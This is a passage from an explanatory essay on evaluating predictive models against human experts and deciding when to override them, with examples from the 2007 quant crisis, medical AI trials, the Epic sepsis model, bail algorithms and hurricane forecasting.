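Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the week in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), using a simple strategy of buying shares that had just done badly and selling ones that had just done well. The strategy lost 1.2% on Tuesday, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. They argue that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere, and that this moved prices against every fund with similar holdings and forced some of them to sell too.

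On Thursday night, the people running these models had to decide whether to trust them or cut their positions. The losses were surprisingly weak evidence about whether the models still worked. If a model has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, its expected gain on a single day is only about 6% of its daily standard deviation. A loss of three standard deviations is therefore very unlikely whether or not the model still works, and it raises the odds that the model has stopped working by a factor of only about 1.2. A builder who was 75% sure on Monday that the model worked should still be about 71% sure after such a day.

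The losses did show that the funds had misjudged their risk. Many had borrowed heavily to enlarge their positions. A fund that held four times the positions of the simple strategy would have been down 25% by Thursday night. Friday's rebound would have cut the loss to about 7% if the fund had kept its positions, but selling everything on Thursday would have made the 25% loss permanent. Nobody knew on Thursday that Friday would be better. Another three days like the last three would have left the fund with little more than half its money, and its lenders might have demanded repayment before then.

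Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) describes an argument over whether to override the trading system at Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful computer-driven investment firms. Its founder, Jim Simons, overrode the system and cut positions, while a senior colleague, Peter Brown, wanted to stay with the model. Prices soon recovered, and some staff complained that the override had cost the firm money, but Simons said he would do the same again. They could both have been right, since Brown was defending the model's forecasts and Simons was worried that the firm might not survive if the selling continued.

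A builder can make this choice easier by betting less from the start. The Kelly criterion is a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. At standard US odds, a bettor with a true win rate of 54% has a Kelly stake of 3.4% of their money on each bet. The stake falls to 1.3% if the true rate is 53%, and to zero if it is 52%. Since nobody can measure their own win rate that precisely, experienced bettors often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

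A builder can also cut the stakes and keep running the model. In one KellyBench attempt, GPT-5.4 concluded partway through the season that it couldn't beat the odds, and placed penny bets from then on. A builder who does this loses almost no money and still gets a complete record of the bets the model would have made.

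## How can a model be compared with doctors when outcomes are late or hidden?

A hospital that builds a model to predict which patients have a blocked artery learns the answer only for patients whom a doctor decides to test. Its records contain selective outcomes, meaning outcomes seen only for cases that someone chose to test, treat or release. Courts that decide on bail have the same problem, but someone who builds a model to predict football matches can learn every result even after they stop betting.

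### The patients nobody tested

Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with symptoms that could mean a heart attack. Doctors test 200 of them and find 30 who need treatment. The hospital's model would also have selected 200 people for testing, but the doctors tested only 100 of those. The other 100 went home untested.

| Who would have tested them | Patients | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
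| Doctors and model | 100 | 24 |
| Doctors only | 100 | 6 |
| Model only | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither | 700 | Unknown |

An analyst might count everyone without a positive test as healthy. The doctors' list then contains 30 cases and the model's only 24, so the doctors look better. This method can never favor the model, because it counts none of the additional cases the model would have found.

Scoring both sides only on patients who had the test would give the model credit for the doctors' judgment, because the doctors also suspected every patient counted in the model's score. By this measure, 24% of the model's choices needed treatment, compared with 15% of the doctors', which makes the model look much better.

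Both lists have 200 names, so the one with more cases is better. The model's list is better if more than 6 of the 100 untested people on it need treatment. The 700 people on neither list don't affect this comparison, though both lists miss any cases among them.

A model's forecasts can be far too high for untested patients even if they are perfectly calibrated on tested ones, so they can't safely stand in for the missing outcomes. Suppose the model gives each of the 100 untested patients a 20% risk, because 20% of tested patients with similar records needed treatment. The doctors also saw these patients in person, which gave them information the model lacked. If they tested the patients who looked gray and sweaty and sent home the ones who looked well, the true rate among those sent home might be 3%.

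### Who should have had a heart attack test?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, avoided much of this problem. They used records of about 250,000 emergency visits to a large US hospital and repeated the main analysis on national data from Medicare, the US insurance program for older people. They trained a model to predict whether testing a patient for a heart attack would lead to treatment for a blocked artery, using patients whom doctors had tested. Then they compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions on other patients.

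Unnecessary tests can be identified even when outcomes are known only for tested patients, because the results of those tests are on record. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and very few of them needed treatment. A 2019 working version of the study estimated that just over half of the expensive heart attack tests in the Medicare sample were wasted.

Finding patients who should have had a test is harder. Mullainathan and Obermeyer couldn't know what a test would have shown, so they looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Those the model rated as high-risk often had heart attacks or other serious heart problems, or died. Doctors might have had good reasons not to test some of them, such as being too frail for surgery, so the analysis left out patients whose records suggested such a reason.

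Records can't rule out every good reason a doctor may have had for a decision, so the study also used a natural experiment. Some emergency shifts test more patients than others, and patients don't choose their shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one shift tests 20% of its high-risk patients and another tests 40%, and that 8% of all high-risk patients on the first shift and 7% on the second die within a year. If the patients are otherwise alike, the 20 extra tests per 100 patients prevented one death. In the real data, high-risk patients also did better if they arrived on a shift that tested more, but low-risk patients did not.

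This is good evidence that doctors were testing the wrong people, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the hospital gave them the model, because they might ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

### When doctors write the answer key

Even when every patient has a recorded diagnosis, that diagnosis may be another doctor's opinion. Medical researchers use the term "reference standard" for whatever they treat as the right answer. If that standard is a panel's opinion, researchers can't show that a model is better than the panel, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake.

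Suppose a panel reads 100 scans for signs of a tumor and gets 90 right. If the panel's readings are used as the answer key, a model that gets all 100 right will score 90%, because it disagrees with the panel's ten mistakes. A doctor who makes the same ten mistakes and five others gets only 85 right but scores 95%.

A panel of specialists can still help judge less specialized doctors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave general cardiologists the past records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another could consult AMIE, a medical AI system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Specialists who didn't know which assessment was which preferred the one made with AMIE for 46.7% of patients and the one made without it for 32.7%. They found clinically significant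 errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it.

So AMIE probably brought the general cardiologists closer to what specialists would do. The study can't show whether the patients would have lived longer. The specialists' comments suggest that they liked the AI-assisted answers partly for being more thorough, though they also complained about excessive detail. If AMIE had recommended something right that the specialists didn't believe, they would have marked it down.

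### The Epic sepsis model

A reference standard can also depend on what doctors did. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, is hard to recognize early and has no single test. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model to warn doctors about sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Studies of sepsis prediction models usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers there found an AUC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients,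 and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from the reference standard. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and dropped scores that came after a doctor had acted, because a warning at that point may be correct but is too late to help.

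In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

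The second row uses alert thresholds that catch 60% of cases. Version 2 is clearly better, but most alerts are still false. This time the outside results matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The test at the Michigan hospital also left out 30% of sepsis cases, because these patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour, before the model had the blood count it needs for a reliable score.

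Older results still affect the model's reputation. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a 2026 review that found an average AUC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies in the review were of its first-generation models. That is a fair reply for hospitals that have switched to version 2, but in August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using version 1, compared with 95 using version 2.

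The AUC also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUCs were 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The AUC also changes with whether one counts patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. Counting patients gives the model credit for one high score at any time before the sepsis began, but a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs to know how much the current score means.

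Even with these methods, the standard used to judge the model depends partly on what doctors did. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a lab test for microbes. So if the model flagged a patient whose sepsis the doctors had missed completely, the alert counted as false. The opposite error was also possible because the model was already in use. An alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which could then make the alert count as correct.

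### Waiting for the missed cancers

A randomized trial avoids these problems by comparing groups of patients instead of individual predictions. If researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the model's help, the two groups should be similar at the start. Researchers can then count deaths or missed diseases in each group without knowing what a test would have shown for each patient.

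The best example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, AI software gave each mammogram in the other group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of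 the interval, an 18% increase, was just within that limit. The result makes it unlikely that AI-supported screening misses many more cancers, but doesn't show that it misses fewer.

The trial also found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and that false alarms were equally common. The increase in cancers caught is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the 76 additional cancers that screening found. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers and missed 82 with AI, and found 262 and missed 93 without it. If the only change had been the drop from 93 missed cancers to 82, the share caught would have risen to only 76%. Finding the additional cancers early probably helped some women, but other cancers might have been safely left until the next screening, or never caused harm.

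AI-supported screening would be useful even if it only matched standard screening on interval cancers, because it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But radiologists still read every mammogram, so the MASAI trial didn't test how the software would do alone. Nearly five years also passed between the first screening and the final paper, and by then a hospital could probably buy better software.

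### Language models on written cases

Researchers can get results much faster by giving the same written case to doctors alone, to doctors with a language model and to the model alone, then comparing all three responses with an answer key.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested 92 doctors on five cases based on real patients. The doctors had to decide what to do next as they learned more about each patient. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

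*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes an earlier trial on diagnosis, in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the doctors' reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 could have had most of that gain by copying its answers, so they must have either not asked it the right questions or overridden it when it was right.

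GPT-4 is several generations old, so these trials probably understate what current models can do alone. They are weaker evidence of whether doctors would make better use of a stronger model. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a more recent randomized trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis. Using the model saved doctors time but didn't make their diagnoses more accurate.

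Written cases also leave out a large part of a doctor's work, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to write down. Dawes thought people were best at choosing and coding the inputs, and whoever wrote the case has done that for the model.

Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports that on real charts, which are messier, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases early in an emergency visit, compared with about 50% to 55% for doctors. The charts came from 76 patients at a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. With so few patients, each percentage has a standard error of between 5 and 6 points, so the size of the model's lead is quite uncertain. The model also worked from notes that staff had written after seeing the patient,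 and its answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. The study called for clinical trials.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report such a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they were free to ignore.

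The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of doctors reviewed possible failures without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

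The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and only 401 in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the trial estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. This rules out a large harm and is compatible with a modest benefit.

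The trial was too small to be conclusive. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients. For rarer outcomes such as death, they cite an estimate of more than 100,000 patients.

The study would have been reported as a success if it had been judged by expert opinion. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as clearly better. But the officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care.

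The reviewers looked at 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. The reviewers thought the officers' decision whether to follow it was justified in just 28% of cases. If the reviewers were right, the same model might do more good with officers who trusted it more. The trial had no group in which the model decided alone, so we can't tell from it how well that would have worked.

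A trial's design can also change how much doctors use a model. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that people who see a model's advice on only some of their cases may ignore it to keep their decisions consistent. A trial that randomizes patients one by one could then underestimate the effect of giving doctors the model for every patient. The Kenyan trial avoided this by randomizing the officers.

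How people use a tool can also change during a trial. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed such changes. They suggest giving some people the tool from the start, giving it to others later, and taking it away from a third group partway through. Comparing these groups shows whether people use the tool better or worse with practice, and whether they lose skill after losing access to the tool.

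### What a hospital can do before it has a trial

A hospital can start by running the model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone. Dutta and colleagues did this with the sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. Because the doctors never saw the scores, an alert could not prompt an order for antibiotics that would then make the alert look correct. The hospital can also measure how often the model identifies a patient before the doctors do. If it asks doctors to write down their own estimate of each patient's risk before the results arrive, it will have the same kind of log as the football builder.

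The hospital needs to do this with its own patients. The Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. The first version of the model was also less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

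A silent run can't show what was wrong with patients nobody tested. To find out, the hospital has to test or follow up a random sample of them. If doctors pick the patients who worry them most, the known outcomes will again come from a selected group.

In the example at the start, the model's list was better if more than 6% of the patients that only the model would have tested needed treatment. About 1,000 of every 10,000 arrivals would be such patients. Suppose the hospital offers the test to a random 200 of them, they all accept, and 24 need treatment. The rate is then 12%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, which is good evidence that the model's list is better. If the test is too risky to give to people whom doctors consider healthy, the hospital can phone a random sample after two weeks and again after a month. It will miss diseases that cause no trouble in that time, but it will learn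 about most heart attacks and deaths.

Patients whom neither the doctors nor the model would have tested are much harder to check, because so few of them are ill. If the hospital tests a random 100 of them and finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That would mean 21 missed cases in every 1,000 arrivals, compared with the 30 that the doctors found. Lowering the upper limit from 21 missed cases to two would take about 1,000 tests, all negative, so a phone call is usually the only practical way to check this group.

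## If the model is better on average, when should the builder still override it?

A builder's own forecasts may still be useful when the model has the better record. Suppose both forecast the attendance at every home match. The model is typically off by 1,000 people and the builder by 1,500, and neither runs too high or too low on average. If they tend to go wrong on different matches, averaging the two forecasts will cancel some of the errors.

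J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published a formula for the best average in 1969. Let M and B be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the model's and the builder's errors, and let r be the correlation between the errors. The most accurate average gives the builder a weight of

(M² − rMB) / (M² + B² − 2rMB)

and gives the model the rest. In thousands of people, with M = 1.0, B = 1.5 and r = 0.3, the builder's weight is 0.55/2.35, or 0.23. The typical error of this average is

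√[M²B²(1 − r²) / (M² + B² − 2rMB)]

which comes to 0.93. The builder's weaker forecasts have therefore cut the model's error by 7%. A simple average of the two would have an error of 1.02, slightly worse than the model alone.

| Correlation of the errors | Builder's weight | Typical error of the best average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
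| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.98 |

When the correlation equals M/B, here 0.67, the builder's forecasts add nothing. Above that, the weight on them turns negative because the builder mostly repeats the model's errors in an exaggerated form. A negative weight is rarely worth using, since a small mistake in estimating the correlation can change the weight's sign.

Forecasts from two equally accurate builders can therefore deserve different weights. A builder who talks to the ticket office should get more weight than one who studies the same past attendances as the model, because the second builder will make many of the same mistakes as the model.

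### Finding the weight in a log

The same method works for probabilities. A weight of 0.23 on the builder's 45% moves Saturday's forecast from the model's 62% to 58%.

A builder can estimate the weight from a log of both forecasts. Suppose the log has 100 matches in which the model put the home side's chance of winning at 62% and the builder put it at 45%. If home sides won 62 of those matches, the builder's weight should be 0, and if they won 45, it should be 1. If they won 58, the result is 4 points below the model's forecast, and the two forecasts are 17 points apart, so the builder's weight should be 4/17, or about 0.24.

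When the disagreements vary in size, the estimate is

sum of (b − m)(X − m) ÷ sum of (b − m)²

where b, m and X are again the builder's probability, the model's and the result (1 or 0). The standard error is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the second sum. For the 100 matches above it is 0.29, so the log is compatible with any weight from about −0.3 to 0.8. Bringing the standard error down to 0.1 would take about 865 such matches.

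A slightly wrong weight reduces accuracy only a little. If the right weight is 0.24 and the builder uses 0, the forecast is off by 4 points, which adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. The formula also implies that the weight should be below a half whenever the builder's errors are larger than the model's. A builder without a long log can pick a weight between zero and a quarter and lose little accuracy.

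A blend with a fixed weight is a new version of the model. Using it doesn't count as an override, because the builder makes no choice in each case.

### Broken legs

A fixed weight gives the builder the same small influence in every match, including the few where they know something decisive. Meehl's best-known example is the regular moviegoer who has just broken a leg. If a formula predicts that he will go tonight, we should ignore it rather than average its prediction with our own.

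The broken-leg case is clear because the fact is certain, the formula has no input for it, and people with freshly broken legs almost never go to the movies. A football equivalent might be a virus that sidelines the home side's whole first team, so the club has to field teenagers. A builder could then reasonably cut the forecast from 62% to 25%. The goalkeeper's broken finger is also missing from the model, but it only lowers the forecast to 57%.

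People can start to see broken legs where there are none. Suppose the model calls each match as a home win or not, and is right in 60% of ordinary matches but only 20% of matches with a real broken leg. Overriding a call reverses it. If 100 matches include five broken legs, overriding those five calls adds three correct calls on average. Each override in an ordinary match loses 0.2 correct calls on average, so 15 of these mistaken overrides cancel the gain. If the model were right in 90% of ordinary matches, four would be enough.

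False alarms are also hard to notice in a noisy domain. About six of those 15 baseless overrides will turn out right by luck, and the builder may well remember them as insights.

At the break-even point in this example, 10 of the 20 overrides are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a general version in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose the model is more accurate than the person, and the person always keeps an answer that the two agree on. Then the person's final decisions beat the model's only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrode it.

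### Small adjustments and large ones

Companies that forecast sales have produced a large record of overrides. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies whose staff could adjust the output of statistical software. The companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average, and one of them, a food manufacturer, adjusted 91%.

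At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes increased the error. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because managers usually want solid information before making a large change that they might have to defend later. Many small changes seemed to be a way for forecasters to show that they were doing their job.

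Football has a similar pattern for a simpler reason. If the builder's new figure is exactly right, an override improves the expected Brier score by the square of the change. Cutting 62% to 25% because of the virus improves it by 0.137, while cutting 62% to 57% because of the goalkeeper improves it by 0.0025. The builder would need 55 perfect goalkeeper adjustments to match one perfect virus adjustment, though making an adjustment larger doesn't make the reason for it any better.

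The direction of the adjustments also mattered. More than a third of the upward adjustments at these three companies should have been downward. If the staff had made only their downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by over 20 points. Part of that difference comes from how the companies' errors were measured, since a forecast can be more than 100% too high but never more than 100% too low. But Fildes and Goodwin found that downward adjustments also did better on median error, so optimism about sales is probably part of the explanation too.

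The retailer's upward adjustments doubled its average error, from 32% to 65%. Staff were often estimating how much stock would cover unusually high demand and using that estimate as the forecast. Someone who builds a football model makes the same mistake if they lower a 62% forecast to 55% because losing the bet would hurt. They should leave the forecast at 62% and reduce the stake.

Economists who adjust their models have a better record. In *Man vs. Model?* (1990), Stephen McNees compared four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models with three models that ran without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall. Adjusting a given model's forecasts also improved them more often than not, but the forecasters tended to adjust too much.

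These findings are consistent because an adjustment in the right direction improves the forecast as long as it is less than twice the ideal size. If the model gives 62% for Saturday and the right probability is 58%, lowering the forecast to 56% helps, lowering it to 54% leaves it as far off as before, and lowering it to 45% makes it much worse. A builder who is sure of the direction but not the size should therefore make a smaller adjustment than they feel inclined to.

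Adjusting individual predictions is a poor way to account for a pattern that the builder thinks the model has missed. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, warns that people tend to see patterns that aren't there in noisy data. It recommends adjusting only for important information that the model lacks. If the builder suspects that home advantage has shrunk, they should test that on all the matches and change the model if it has, instead of taking a few points off whichever home sides look weak.

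### The bail judges

In many US courts, judges receive an advisory risk score when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 such judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

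The main difficulty is that nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how such people behave when free. Angelova and colleagues used those cases to estimate how often released people would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of people as each judge did.

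By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though that figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

The good judges had no more experience than the weaker ones, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and in similar-looking cases. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of risk. After hearing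 a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk people.

In *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), the algorithm uses only recorded facts, while the judge is also influenced by useful details that nobody recorded and by noise such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. An override helps only if the useful details outweigh the noise. Someone who builds a football model and has just watched the home side lose 5–0 has the same problem, because the defeat is vivid but the score is already in the model's data.

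Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for luck, so skill at overriding does last. But Angelova and colleagues warn that estimates of individual judges' performance are generally too imprecise to rely on, even with hundreds of cases per judge. A builder who has made a dozen overrides therefore has no good reason to be sure of being in the top 10%.

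### When the score did worse than the judge

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 cases in which a judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signature. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw a risk score and a recommendation based on it.

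Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often, by 5.6 percentage points, but did not make the decisions more accurate. The score alone did worse than the judge, with or without the score's help. A large language model acting alone did worse too. (These are interim results from the trial.)

The score never decided a case on its own in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out the range of results it could have produced. They could do this fairly well because the score was usually harsher than the judge when the two disagreed. In cases where the judge didn't see the score, about 69% of disagreements involved the score recommending cash bail and the judge releasing the person on a signature, so the records show how those people behaved after release.

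The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. The Dane County trial tested the recommendation together with its cutoff for requiring bail. The main problem was recommending bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues compared the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate, so a badly chosen cutoff could not count against the algorithm. A score can rank people well by risk even if its cutoff is much too strict.

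If a builder's overrides nearly all go in one direction, the cutoff may be wrong. If the football model recommends a bet whenever its forecast is 1 point above the price, and the builder keeps refusing, the builder should probably raise the cutoff to 5 points and then follow the model's recommendations.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of this research. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The effects below are in standard deviations.

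| Comparison | Average effect of combining |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |
| Against the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |

People usually did better with an AI's advice than without it, but when the AI was better than they were, using the AI alone would have worked better still. A builder whose model is better on average is in that situation.

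In one group of experiments, an AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong about it.

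In tasks like these, the person sees exactly what the AI sees, so they can't know a decisive fact that the AI lacks, such as a broken leg. The results are better evidence about second-guessing a model than about using private information. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

Campagner and colleagues looked at seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the share of overrides in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong.

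| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

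Doctors and AI together beat either one alone in only the last three studies, which are also the three where more than half of the overrides were right. In all three, the doctors alone were at least as good as the AI, so none of the seven studies shows doctors improving on an AI that was better than they were. However, five of the seven used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a real one's.

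### Hurricane tracks in 2026

Weather forecasters learn from feedback faster than most experts, so they should be good at knowing when to override a model. The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's AI model in its official forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The center's forecasters can see the track the model predicts for a storm and depart from it whenever they think they know better.

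In 2026 the model alone has predicted storm paths more accurately than the official forecast. Up to September 6, it was better by as much as 30% at five days, according to figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in mid-October.

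If the model's errors are 30% smaller than the official forecast's, the formula for combining forecasts gives the official track no weight once the correlation between the two forecasts' errors reaches 0.7. A correlation that high is plausible, because the official forecast draws on the model and both start from the same observations. Someone who wants only the most accurate five-day track should probably use the model's alone.

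But the center also wants its forecast to be steady, because officials deciding on an evacuation need one that doesn't change direction every six hours. The model's track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, as it did at first with Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii in September, so the center moves its own track gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. The season's averages can't show how much of the gap comes from this policy and how much from forecasters trusting other models or their own judgment too much.

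Human forecasters can also give too much weight to models that used to be the best. Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, conventional models initially sent it toward Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Averaging the two would have put the landfall too far west. One storm is weak evidence, but a forecaster who relied on the models' records from the previous two seasons would have favored DeepMind's.

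For storm strength, however, the model only matched the official forecast, and the best results came from a formula that combines several models and corrects their biases as the season goes on. A University at Albany team tested the model on 385 cyclones from June 2022 to May 2026, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news story. More than one day ahead, the model was about as accurate as human forecasters, but it tended to underestimate storms' peak strength.

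A forecaster who knows this could raise the model's peak winds storm by storm, but a fixed correction would be more consistent. The European weather center found that its AI model badly underestimated storm strength, and in August it introduced an automatic correction. In tests on the 2025 storms, Lowry reports, the correction cut the model's errors on storm strength to a third. The correction also left forecasters free to focus on storms that are unusual in ways no formula covers.

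### Changing the model instead of overriding it

Unlike ordinary users, a builder can override the model by changing its settings. Suppose they see the model's 62%, think it is far too high, and look for an error. The model halves the weight of old matches every 347 days. That seems slow for a team in such poor form, so the builder tries 120 days, and the forecast drops to 51%. They accept this as the model's forecast and don't log an override.

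But the builder chose 120 days because of the forecast it gave. If they could defend any setting from 100 to 500 days, and the forecast ranges from 50% to 66% across those settings, they can move the forecast most of the way to their own 45% without admitting that they disagree with the model. After a season of such edits, the model's logged forecasts will nearly always match the builder's, and nobody will be able to tell from the log whether either set is accurate.

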